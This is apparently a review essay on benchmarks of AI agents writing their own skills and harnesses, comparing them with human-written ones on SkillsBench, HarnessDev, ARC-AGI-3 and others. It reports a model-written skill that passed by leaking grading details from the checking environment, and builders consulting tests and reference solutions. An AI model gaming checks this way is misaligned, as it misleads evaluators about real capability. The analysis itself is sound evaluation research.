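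In one task, agents use US streamflow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Agents without skills improvised their statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The human-written skill contained instructions and function calls for fitting a Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard method. With it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

The tasks run under three conditions. In the first, the agent gets only the instruction and the data. In the second, the environment also contains skills written by people. The instruction doesn't mention them, so the agent has to notice their short descriptions and decide to open them. In the third, the model writes its own skills.

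### One session writes, another solves

One session of the model writes the skills, and a separate session of the same model solves the task. The first session receives the task without the human-written skills, plus a skill from Anthropic on how to write skills. Its instructions are to inspect the task and write skill packages that would help a fresh solver, but not to solve the task itself. The second session receives the unmodified task and the packages, but none of the first session's reasoning. The first session therefore has access to the same task that will be scored, but gets no feedback on whether its skills work.

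| Condition | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-written skills | 34.9% (−8.1) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
| Human-written skills | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

With three runs per task, the standard error of each difference is about four points if the runs are independent. The fall for Claude Code is about two standard errors and the other two are nearly three, so chance is unlikely to explain all three. A few of the runs with self-written skills are missing, but even if all of them had succeeded, no fall would shrink by more than about three points.

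Claude Code also ran at its "max" effort level with self-written skills but at "high" in the baseline. More effort normally helps, so this difference probably makes self-written skills look less harmful than they are, although longer reasoning can also use up the time allowed for a task.

In the first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, self-written skills lowered the average by less, 1.3 points across five configurations, while human-written skills raised it by 16.2 points across seven. The agent in that version wrote down what it knew and then worked on the task in the same session. The newer version separates the two sessions, which may explain the larger drops, but the models and tasks also changed.

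*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, interpreted the −1.3 as a sign that models cannot yet reliably write the procedures they benefit from reading, and called for independent replication. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since provided a replication in *Skill∞*, where GPT-6 Luna scored 42.9% on 83 of the tasks with one-shot self-written skills and 45.5% with no skills. Across these studies, writing a skill in advance brings no average gain, and the size of the loss depends on the setup.

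### How a skill can lower the score

Li and colleagues read a small number of runs, chosen from tasks where results differed sharply between conditions. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs they read, the solver never listed, opened or mentioned the self-written packages.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the headline scores. A package the solver never opens cannot lower its score, yet Codex and Gemini CLI show the largest falls. Either the solver opened the packages more often in the unaudited runs, or something else differed between the conditions. One possibility is how runs were selected. For the two main conditions, Li and colleagues used timed-out runs only when they had no normally completed run to replace them, which may have raised the baseline score. The safest reading is that one-shot skills did not help, with some doubt about how much of the fall they caused.

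The damage is clearer in the Claude Code runs, where the two sessions shared one trial. On a task about converting a 3D model, the skill-writing session used up the trial before the solving session had produced anything. The skill-writing session had made a correct conversion, but it left the file in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task.

Skills that the solver did use could present errors as fact. In one task, the solver had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill wrongly stated, as a "critical gotcha", that the coordinates were in millimetres, and it converted them accordingly. Both solver runs followed the skill and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

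The model-written skill that most clearly outperformed its human-written counterpart contained leaked information about the grading. The task was to fix a web page whose layout shifts, and the builder had worked inside the environment used for grading. It wrote a skill that named the faulty components and listed every element the checks would inspect. All runs with that skill passed, while all runs with the human-written skill failed, but the model's skill would be of little use on any other page.

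### What the human authors knew

The skills written by people had to help with a whole class of tasks. They could not contain a specific task's file names, constants or expected outputs, or a sequence of commands that solves it. Reviewers and an automated agent checked the skills for such leaks.

Even so, the people who contributed these skills knew things the model did not. Many knew the field, as in the flood example. Contributors also submitted each task with its reference solution and checking script, and the most useful skills reflect that kind of knowledge. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found skills that state the exact file format the script inspects or the mathematical property it tests. They advise skill authors to focus on such details because an agent cannot infer them.

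The 3D scan task shows how much this can matter. Its human-written skill warns the agent not to assume the units are millimetres, and the checking script originally rejected answers that made that assumption. Ten days after the runs, the maintainers changed the script to accept the millimetre reading as well. The task instruction had apparently been ambiguous, and the human skill pointed the agent to the reading that the script accepted at the time.

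The selection of tasks further favors the human-written skills. A task had to be much easier with its skills than without them, and reviewers ran agents both ways before accepting it. Human skills will therefore help on this benchmark, but the results don't measure how much they would help on tasks that weren't selected this way.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on its purpose. A company deciding between buying skills and generating them needs to know which work better, wherever the knowledge came from. The 18 to 25 points are a poor measure of a model's own capability, because they partly reflect what the human authors knew. They are still relevant to misuse, since a malicious user can download a good skill too.

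None of this explains why the self-written skills scored below the baseline. The model without skills had the same knowledge as the model that wrote them, and it did better by starting the task right away.

### Trying a skill before relying on it

Later methods let the builder watch a skill in use and then revise it. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported a large gain on these tasks from one such method. A separate program first generates a near copy of each of 83 tasks, with the same kind of test and output but different data and file names. The builder has four fresh agents attempt the copy, each with a different strategy, then compares the runs that passed with those that failed and writes a skill. In a second round, new agents attempt the copy with the skill installed, and the builder fixes whatever in the skill misled them. The builder has no access to the scored task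 in either round.

Skill∞ uses the same copies but adds a step before the main experiment, in which the builder uses the same procedure to improve the written instructions it follows for improving skills. The builder then produces up to four revised versions of each task's skill, and it can select only a version that an independent reviewer has approved.

In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the agent first attempts the scored task without skills. If it produces a usable run, it distils the run into a skill, checks the skill by executing it, and attempts the same task again.

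In all of these experiments the builder and the user are the same model. They differ in what the builder could learn from:

| Method and model | Feedback to the builder | Saw the scored task? | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, Opus 4.7 | None | Yes | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| SkillEvolver, Opus 4.6 | Graded attempts at a near copy, with its tests and solution available | No | 29.9% | 56.9% | 43.6% |
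| Skill∞, GPT-6 Luna | Graded attempts at a near copy, with its tests and solution available | No | 45.5% | 60.7% | 56.4% |
| MUSE-Autoskill, GPT-5.5 | Its own successful run, plus execution checks | Yes | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

The rows use different models, harnesses and selections of tasks, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

The two methods that used near copies had gains over no skills that were far too large to be luck. Their lead over human-written skills is less certain. SkillEvolver scored 13 points higher than the human-written skills with Opus 4.6, but when Tao and colleagues reran it with GPT-6 Luna, it scored 54.5%, two points lower than the human-written skills.

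Skill∞'s lead of 4.3 points is 18 more successes in 415 runs, and 13 of those came from five mathematics tasks, where it scored 92% against 40% for the human skills. On the other 78 tasks the two are about one point apart, and the human skills are well ahead in cybersecurity, science and finance. Skill∞ also led when Tao and colleagues changed the model (66.5% against 61.2%) and when they changed the harness (56.9% against 53.3%), but these tests used the same tasks. Without the refined instructions it scored 55.9%, just below the human skills. Overall, the self-written skills seem to have matched the human ones, and may have surpassed them on some kinds of task.

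They did so with help from the graders. Skill∞'s starting instructions tell the builder to read the source code of the near copy's tests and to consult its reference solution when needed. One task asks the agent to export the parts of a 3D scene, and without a useful skill the agent failed every time. The builder found the rule for assigning shapes to parts in the program that generates the correct answers, and wrote it into the skill. The agent then passed all five runs of the scored task. The human authors had much the same advantage, so comparing Skill∞ with human skills is more even than the comparison in SkillsBench, but neither side relies only on what the model knows.

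Practising on a near copy of every scored task also gives the builder an advantage, because each skill serves only one task. An evaluator's development tasks usually come from the same field as the held-out tasks but don't match them one to one. SkillEvolver's worst failure suggests that a skill can do harm when the match is loose. It practised on a medical form, learned to leave unmentioned boxes empty, and then failed all five attempts at a court form that the agent had filled in correctly without any skill.

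### Skills distilled from success

With MUSE-Autoskill, the agent scored 6.5 points higher than it did with no skills and 6.3 points lower than it did with human-written skills. Results were sharply divided among the 75 tasks, which these averages don't show.

The agent produced a usable skill for 47 tasks. On those it scored 74.9% with no skills, 81.2% with human skills and 85.2% with its own. Lin and colleagues count the other 28 tasks as zero in the self-written condition. Their averages imply that the agent also scored zero on those tasks without skills, so this scoring does not put its own skills at a disadvantage against having none. With human skills it scored about 24% on them, which accounts for all of the human skills' overall lead over self-written ones.

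A skill distilled from a successful run can make the success easier to repeat. On a task about programming a car's cruise control, the agent succeeded in two of five runs without the skill and in all five with it. The method needs a first success, so it cannot help with tasks that the agent never solves. Such skills would make a single attempt more reliable, but an evaluator who already reports pass@k would learn little from them about the limits of the model's ability.

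Lin and colleagues acknowledge that even the gain in reliability may be overstated, because they tested each skill on the task that produced it. They inspected the skills and found no hard-coded answers, though some contained file names and numerical ranges from the original run. On SkillLearnBench, a separate benchmark with 100 task instances, the conditions ranked in the same order: 43% without skills, 48% with self-written skills and 72% with human-written ones.

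Skill∞ scored 30.5% on 19 tasks that GPT-6 Luna never solved, either alone or with human skills. Comparing this score with human skills is unfair because the group includes only tasks where those skills failed. The comparison with the unaided agent is more informative. Access to reference solutions is a likely reason for the difference from MUSE-Autoskill.

### Executable tools against reference tools

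A bad skill may go unnoticed because skills are mostly text, whereas bad code at least crashes. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models build working tools from a plain description of what users need. The model has to decide which tools to provide, define their inputs and write a program that serves them to an agent. The benchmark draws on 86 existing tool servers with 508 tools and uses the original versions as the reference.

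The same small model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, uses every toolkit, to separate the quality of the tools from the skill of their user. It attempts the benchmark's tasks with the new tools and again with the reference tools, and the score is its success with the new tools relative to its success with the reference tools. The builder never sees the 9,441 unit tests that check individual tools.

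GPT-5.1's tools reached 0.37 of the reference level when written in one pass, and Gemini 3 Flash's reached 0.10. The models then got up to ten steps to run and repair their code, and GPT-5.1 rose to 0.60 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.58. Most of Gemini's servers had at first failed to start or stay responsive, but the share that did both rose from 14% to 98%.

These models are old, and some figures in the paper's text disagree with its main table, so the exact values should be read with caution. The reference tools also had an advantage because the model that wrote the tasks was given the tools' definitions. Still, every model that Xia, Hu and colleagues tested in both modes did better when it could run what it had written, and none matched the reference tools.

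### What feedback supplies

The Tool-Genesis builders improved using only the results of running their code, with no outside knowledge of the right answer. Much of the difference between one-shot writing and writing with feedback may come from mistakes in the first draft that its author can fix but doesn't notice without feedback.

A skill may fail because of its description rather than its procedure. SkillEvolver's first skill for a household-planning task contained the right procedure, but its description didn't lead the agent to open it, and every run failed. After the builder rewrote only the description, the agent opened the skill and passed in every run. One-shot writers in SkillsBench had no way of discovering that their skills went unread. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that model-written skills often beat handcrafted ones, which seems to contradict SkillsBench.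 The way the skills were delivered may partly explain this result. The model answered in a single call with the skill supplied alongside the task, so it could not overlook the skill or use solving time to write it.

The best controlled evidence on skills comes from a baseline in the SkillEvolver experiments. For this baseline, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues automated Anthropic's skill-writing procedure and gave it the same near copies. One sub-agent read the copy's tests and solution in full, and others compared trial runs with and without the skill. But the procedure graded those runs itself, without results from the real checking script. The baseline scored 33.9%, only four points higher than using no skills, and cost $6.97 per task. SkillEvolver scored 48.2% after one round and 56.9% after two, for $3.92.

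Access to the answers was therefore not enough, and neither was practice that the model graded itself. The successful method used real results from fresh agents, and about two thirds of its gain over no skills came in the first round, when the builder watched graded attempts before writing anything. The two procedures also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grading. No one ran the opposite test, which would give the builder real pass-or-fail results but withhold the tests and solutions. This is the most important missing condition for an evaluator, because it would show how much a model can improve its toolkit without using knowledge from the people who wrote the benchmark.

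Feedback doesn't guarantee a gain. In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), self-written skills that the model revised only after failures lowered scores by 2.6 points on average, and skills it revised at every opportunity raised them by 0.4. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) gave cybersecurity agents skills distilled from earlier runs and found a gain of 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. It argues that such a skill is a lossy summary of feedback that the agent can get again in full from the environment it is attacking. By that reasoning, self-written skills should help most when the agent that writes them can observe something that the agent using them cannot. SkillEvolver and Skill∞ fit this description, since only the agents writing the skills saw graded results. One-shot writing is the opposite case, because the agent solving the task can see everything the writer saw and can also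 test its ideas on the task.

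## Building the whole harness from almost nothing: HarnessDev

The SkillsBench agents wrote skills for harnesses that people had already built. In *HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote almost the whole harness. Each of six models started from a *seed*, a small harness that runs but scores zero on every benchmark. The seed can parse a model's output and comes with a few basic tools and a log. The model has to add a control loop, rules for using the tools, memory and a way of checking answers.

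In the creation stage, the model gets the seed and a few example cases and builds a complete harness. It then works through hidden test tasks inside that harness. Each model does this three times, and its score is the average. In the evolution stage, the model revises its harness over ten rounds, using results from a visible set of tasks, and the researchers measure the change on held-out tasks. They also count the tokens each harness uses, so that a model can't rely on unlimited token use to raise its accuracy.

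### Scores beside the human references

The test tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro and four other benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs), BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web), EQ-Bench3 (writing) and MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions, scored by how often the agent wins a medal). For each benchmark, Wu and colleagues give the score of a mature human-built harness as a reference.

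| Benchmark and number of tasks | Self-built harness | Human reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (731) | 69.3 (Opus 4.8) | 80.0 | −10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | 68.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 88.8 | −20.0 |
| BrowseComp (1,266) | 52.4 (Opus 4.8) | 92.2 | −39.8 |
| EQ-Bench3 (46) | 84.6 (Opus 4.8) | 83.7 | +0.9 |
| MLE-bench (75) | 32.9 (Opus 4.8) | 24.0 | +8.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall average of the models, at 67.8, compared with 86.2 for the references. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored about 55, and Seed 2.0 Pro scored lowest, at 22.8. The references' average covers four benchmarks and leaves out MLE-bench, where Opus had its clearest win. Including MLE-bench would shrink the gap between Opus and the references from 18 points to about 13.

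The two wins are weaker evidence than the losses. A lead of 0.9 points on 46 writing tasks is a tie. Writing tasks also require little of a harness beyond passing the prompt to the model and returning the text, so the score probably depends mostly on the model. The MLE-bench lead is six or seven competitions out of 75, over a reference that wins no medal in three quarters of the 75.

Coding and search runs are longer, so a weakness in the harness has more time to do damage. Only one of the 18 self-built code harnesses saved its progress periodically. Wu and colleagues also found step and length limits fixed at values that suited one model, and checking routines that passed the builder's own tests but failed on the hidden tasks.

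These faults may not explain the whole gap, because the references did not always run on the same model as the self-built harnesses. Each benchmark has one reference score for all six models, so for at least five of them the gap reflects differences in both harness and model. A single reference also can't match the token budgets of all the self-built harnesses, because their token use varied widely. And a mature harness doesn't guarantee 80% on SWE-Bench Pro. In a separate study discussed below, Codex solved 57 of 100 tasks from that benchmark running GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.5. Missing machinery alone is also unlikely to have lowered Opus's score by 11 points, given how well the bare command-line agent does on Scale AI's leaderboard.

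Averaging the three attempts also makes self-building look worse than it would in an evaluation that kept the best of the three.

### Ten rounds of revision

Feedback improved the harnesses mostly on the tasks it came from. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen 3.7 Max gained 13.9 points on these visible tasks and 1.4 on the held-out ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 13.4 and 3.2, and GPT-5.5 gained 5.9 and 3.8. Only Opus 4.8 gained more on the held-out tasks (4.4 points) than on the visible ones (3.0). When Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the revised harnesses in place of the models that built them, only the one Opus built still showed a held-out gain.

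Part of the shortfall came from code that the models added to handle problems in the visible tasks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these mechanisms never ran on other tasks. The models also judged their own progress badly. Of nine harnesses they declared final, only two matched the best held-out score the same builder had reached along the way. An evaluator should therefore save every version and not rely on the model's opinion of which is best.

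### The same model in both harnesses

A fairer way to compare a model's harness with human work is to run the same model in both its own harness and a human-built one, at the same effort setting. Xu (2026) did this with four models in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*. Each model started from a 49-line program with a short prompt, a command line and a simple loop. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, read the full records and grades, and rewrote the harness. Xu then tested the final version on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks.

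| Model | Seed | Human-built harness | Self-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 59.6% (Codex) | 60.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 58.9% (Claude Code) | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 54.3% (Claude Code) | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 54.8% (Codex) | 37.2% |

For the first three models, the self-built and human-built harnesses are statistically tied. The GPT-5.6 Sol result is the most convincing, because Xu repeated the whole process three times and the final scores ranged only from 60.2% to 61.0%. The GLM models also had an easier baseline to match, since Claude Code was not made for them. All the margins are narrow, and even Codex's 3.9-point lead over the 49-line seed has a confidence interval that just includes zero.

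GPT-5.6 Luna damaged its own harness. In the first round, it added a routine that deletes old messages when the conversation grows long. The routine sometimes deleted messages the model still needed, including simulated users' requests, so runs became longer. Luna took the long runs as a sign of useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. Xu's procedure accepts any new version that runs, without checking whether it scores better. Comparing each version with the last on a few validation tasks would probably have caught the problem.

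Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out, which are close to what METR calls spurious failures. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain came instead from runs that had ended normally with a wrong answer.

### Two benchmarks that start from a working harness

Two benchmarks from August 2026 measure how well models improve a working harness. In both, a different and usually weaker model uses the harness, so the benchmarks test the builder's engineering. A high score does not show that the builder would perform better with its own tools.

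*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models up to 20 rounds to improve a simple loop with a command line, used by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These nine models could see results on 160 validation tasks, and the final score came from 448 held-out tasks in search, office work and general assistance. The starting loop scored 29.7. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 46.3, the largest gain, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 45.8. A combination of three human-built harnesses, one for each domain, scored 47.5.

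About 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6 points came from search, where the seed had no tool for searching or reading the web and scored 11.7. The best search score with a self-built harness was Opus's 46.5, almost the same as the human harness's 46.7. On the general tasks, a model-built harness scored 59.4 and the human harness 56.3. Huang and colleagues describe this as models beating human engineering, but the difference is two tasks out of 64 in a single run. In office work, the human harness scored 43.9 and no model scored above 41.7.

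Evo-Bench's search result casts doubt on HarnessDev's 40-point gap in search. Half of Evo-Bench's search tasks come from BrowseComp, and the same model ran both the human harness and its rivals. The Evo-Bench builders had far more feedback than models get in HarnessDev's creation stage, which may explain some of the difference. But HarnessDev's evolution stage also supplied feedback, and its average held-out gains were small. A stronger model or a larger budget behind HarnessDev's human reference probably explains much of the remaining gap.

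Evo-Bench can't show how much a better harness would add on ordinary tasks, because Huang and colleagues discarded tasks on which better harnesses did not score higher and favoured those that tracked harness quality most closely. They selected the tasks using 12 harnesses written by four models, and later ranked three of those models on the benchmark. They ran each experiment only once, although validation scores for identical code varied by 2.2 points. Some builders stopped on a poor version. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, reached 46.5 on the validation tasks in its third round but submitted a harness that scored 42.6. The builder alone cost from under $1 to more than $500.

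Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, put more effort into measuring the noise. They tested five builders, each working inside two different coding products, and ran every combination twice on four tasks. Builders could read individual results on development cases but saw only total scores on validation cases. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that a builder achieves:

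*g* = (final score − seed score) / (1 − seed score).

A builder that raises a harness from 40% to 70% has *g* = 0.5. The highest average *g* ranged from 0.63 on OfficeQA, which asks questions about a collection of documents, to 0.29 on Terminal-Bench. The weakest builder, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no measurable difference on Terminal-Bench or on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents.

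For most submitted harnesses, the test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. Ursekar and colleagues can't tell whether the builders overfitted to the validation cases or whether the test cases were harder.

They also ran five unmodified public harnesses with the same user model on the same test cases. Converting the best *g* on each task back into a raw score allows a direct comparison:

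| Task | Seed | Best model-built harness | Best public harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| GAIA | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 46% | 61% |

The differences on the first three tasks are within the noise. Both columns show the best of several results, selected using the test cases, so both are probably a little too high. Nobody had tuned the public harnesses for these tasks, and a human engineer with the same feedback might have done better. The agent-built harness clearly lost only on Terminal-Bench, which is consistent with HarnessDev's result for command-line work. However, Xu's GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as Codex on a later version of that benchmark.

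Token use varied even between harnesses from the same builder. Claude Opus 5 built one harness in each of two OfficeQA runs inside Claude Code. One used about 3 million tokens for a gain of 0.54, and the other used about 17 million for a similar gain of 0.64. An evaluator's budget should cover the use of the toolkit, and under such a budget these results are very different.

### What people put into the seed

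The gain from a self-built harness depends partly on what people choose to put in the seed. In an extreme case from Xu's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34% on BrowseComp-Plus with the seed, 90% with its own harness and 93% with Codex. BrowseComp-Plus played no part in the five rounds of revision. The seed passed the full output of every command to the model, so a broad text search could print tens of millions of characters, exceed the model's input limit and end the run. This happened on 65 tasks. The self-built harness shortened long outputs, and the model then answered 57 of those 65 correctly. On four other benchmarks outside the revision process, the average gain was only 1.6 points and could have been due to chance.

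The 56-point gain therefore reflects one missing safeguard. Ursekar and colleagues' seed for BrowseComp-Plus scored 46% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 12 points more than Xu's seed with GPT-5.6 Sol. With good harnesses, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores about 72% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90% or more. The two studies used different samples of questions, but a reversal this large is due more to the seeds than to the models.

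Even a seed that scores zero contains human work. HarnessDev's seed supplies the tools and the format for calling them, and the benchmark's design specifies the functions a harness should have, such as managing context and recovering from crashes. A model that had to work out these functions for itself might do worse. Ursekar and colleagues call the seed a "task-specific prior" and note that building on a stub tests construction, while improving a mature agent tests diagnosis and refinement. Their suite includes both, but they did not vary the completeness of the seed for any one task, so nobody knows how much each part of the seed contributes.

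The builder also relies on human work. In HarnessDev, GPT-5.5 wrote its harness inside Codex, and the other five models worked inside Claude Code. Huang and colleagues' builders had a harness inspired by Claude Code, with six extra skills for analysing runs and recording experiments. This help can matter a lot. In HarnessOpt-Bench, switching the coding product around the builder changed *g* by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.142 for switching the builder itself. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 0.49 on OfficeQA inside Codex and 0.29 inside OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

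A high score is still a valid lower bound, but the outside help matters when an evaluator credits the gain to self-building. Xu removed most of that help by having each model revise its harness from inside that same harness. This meant a builder's mistakes also affected its later work. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, had to make its last four revisions inside a harness it had already damaged.

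## Building and revising a harness for unfamiliar games: the ARC-AGI-3 study

On coding and search tasks, self-built harnesses mostly tie with good human-built ones. Models' training data also covers many coding agents, so writing a harness for these tasks may be largely recall. Unfamiliar games leave more room for both invention and failure. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had seven models write complete harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, and then revise them based on experience. The researchers repeated every build three times and tested every version on games not used in building it.

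### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what these controls do and what counts as winning. In the game FT09, for example, the player has to discover that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and in later levels some controls change several tiles at once.

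According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, while the best models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

*s* = min(100 × (*b*/*a*)², 115),

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *b* is the number a typical human tester took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 points. A level that the agent doesn't finish within 5*b* actions earns nothing. The game's score is a weighted average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes all but the last level of a six-level game gets at most 15/21 of the points, or about 71.

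ARC-AGI-3 rewards tool-building more directly than most benchmarks do, because thinking, calling tools and running code don't count as actions. A harness can try thousands of moves in a program that imitates the game, then make only the best one in the real game.

The foundation keeps harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard because their scores partly measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote the harnesses. In its early tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The objection about human ingenuity mostly does not apply if the model writes the harness.

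Plain harnesses can distort scores too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. When the harness kept the reasoning and summarised the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3.

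A model can program much of this remedy itself. *When the harness decides success* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games where the choice of harness was already known to matter a lot. The model scored 72 with a harness that replayed its stored reasoning. Without replay, it scored 63 using ordinary summaries and an instruction to take notes.

### From an almost empty repository to a finished harness

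Lehmann and Vahdati set up nine conditions, each pairing a model with a reasoning-effort setting. All seven models ran at "high" effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also ran at "xhigh". Each condition had three independent builds, for a total of 27. In each build, the same model at the same effort wrote the harness and then used it to play the games.

The builder worked inside OpenCode with a repository that described the benchmark's rules and the price of model calls. The repository also supplied programs for connecting to a game and calling the model, but it had no strategy, worked example or list of functions a harness should have, so the builder had less human design to work from than the builders in HarnessDev. A new harness first had to pass a basic check on two games, which required only that it run properly and make a move. The builder could repair a failed harness up to ten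 times, and all 27 builds passed.

The harness then played five development games. The builder got its code back with the full records, scores and costs, and could change any of the code or none of it. After one more round of play and revision, each build had three versions. Every version played the five development games and 20 held-out games once each, for a total of 2,025 game runs. No person edited the code or gave advice between stages, and the builders saw nothing from the held-out games.

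The prompt told builders to aim mainly for a high score but to use model calls economically, because the evaluation would weigh the score against the cost. The harnesses were therefore not built to get the best possible score at any cost, which complicates using the results to estimate a capability ceiling.

The builders produced very different designs. Some harnesses were short loops that prompted the model for its next few moves. Others split the work between a strategist and an executor, or wrote simulations of the game and searched them for a solution. By the second revision, the median harness had about 2,900 lines of Python.

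### The adaptation gap

The table gives the average held-out score of the three builds in each condition, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Model and effort | First version | After two revisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9 | 94.4 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 42.0 | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 31.3 | 39.9 | +8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 | +2.4 |
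| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| All 27 builds | 24.5 | 27.3 | +2.8 |

The models differed greatly in how well they built harnesses and played with them, but much less in how much they gained from revising them. When Lehmann and Vahdati had some models play with harnesses that other models had built, Terra and Luna seemed to be held back by poor play, and Sonnet by poor harness building.

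On the development games, the two revisions looked far more successful. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference the *adaptation gap*:

*G* = (*D*₂ − *D*₀) − (*T*₂ − *T*₀).

Here *D*₀ and *D*₂ are the average development scores of the first and final versions, and *T*₀ and *T*₂ are their average held-out scores. The development score rose by 8.42 points and the held-out score by 2.80, so *G* = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62. An evaluator who looked only at the development games would have reported a gain three times as large as the gain on the held-out games.

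The most likely explanation for the gap between the development games and the others is that the builders fitted their code to the five games they had seen. The development games were not much easier, since the first versions averaged 26.1 on them and 24.5 on the others. And no one picked out versions with lucky development scores, because the average includes every build's final version. The size of the effect is unclear. The gap has a 95% interval of 1.78 to 9.77, and one development game, R11L, accounts for much of it. Without R11L, the gap shrinks to 3.02. Excluding games affected by interruptions and restarts gives a gap of 4.21, with an interval that just includes zero.

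### How much of this is noise

The held-out gain of 2.80 points has an interval of −1.44 to 7.35, so two revisions may have had no effect on average or may have helped considerably. Fifteen builds scored higher after the revisions than before, and 12 scored lower. Most changes were small, though nine builds gained more than five points and three lost more than five. Without GPT-6 Astra's three builds, the average gain falls to 1.7 points.

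To see how much scores vary by chance, Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished Sol harness ten times on the same 20 games. Its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Scores on individual games varied much more, with a typical standard deviation of about 19 points. Most of the score changes in the 27 builds are small enough to be due to chance.

They also replayed the first and final versions of three builds, three times each. One build's large gain recurred, averaging 30.8 points, and so did another's large loss, averaging 16.6 points. The third build's score again hardly changed between versions.

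With 27 builds, the study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a three-point gain would take about 126 builds, at an estimated cost of $85,000. The study cost at least $18,129 at list prices, about $16,100 of it for playing the games. Writing and revising the code cost only about $1,350, or $50 for all three versions of a harness. At these prices an evaluator can easily afford to have a model build its own harness, but finding out whether the harness is any good is harder.

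### A raised limit and a lost memory

The large gain that held up came from a build by GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort. Its first version scored 20.4 on the held-out games and its second scored 29.2. The records of the second version showed that three development games had ended because they reached the harness's own limit of 100 decisions per game, and that the harness kept paying to store text for reuse but seldom reused it. In the second revision, Sol raised the limit to 120 and stopped the wasteful storage. It also gave the model a view of the animations between moves, a description of the shapes on the grid, and a memory of completed levels.

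The held-out score rose to 53.6, and the cost stayed at about $8 a game. That score was a little lucky, since the same harness averaged 48.5 over ten runs. Because Sol made all the changes at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The decision limit, at least, is the kind of fault that METR would call spurious, and it came from the harness itself.

One of Sol's builds at xhigh effort, by contrast, scored lower after revision. Its first version linked each model call to the previous one, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning, and summarised the history when it grew long. OpenAI credits these two settings with tripling Sol's score. In the first revision, Sol replaced them with separate calls, each carrying a short notebook and the result of the latest move. Over the two revisions, the cost fell from $31.39 to $7.18 a game, and the held-out score fell from 44.0 to 22.0.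 The score was even lower after the first revision, and the second recovered part of the loss.

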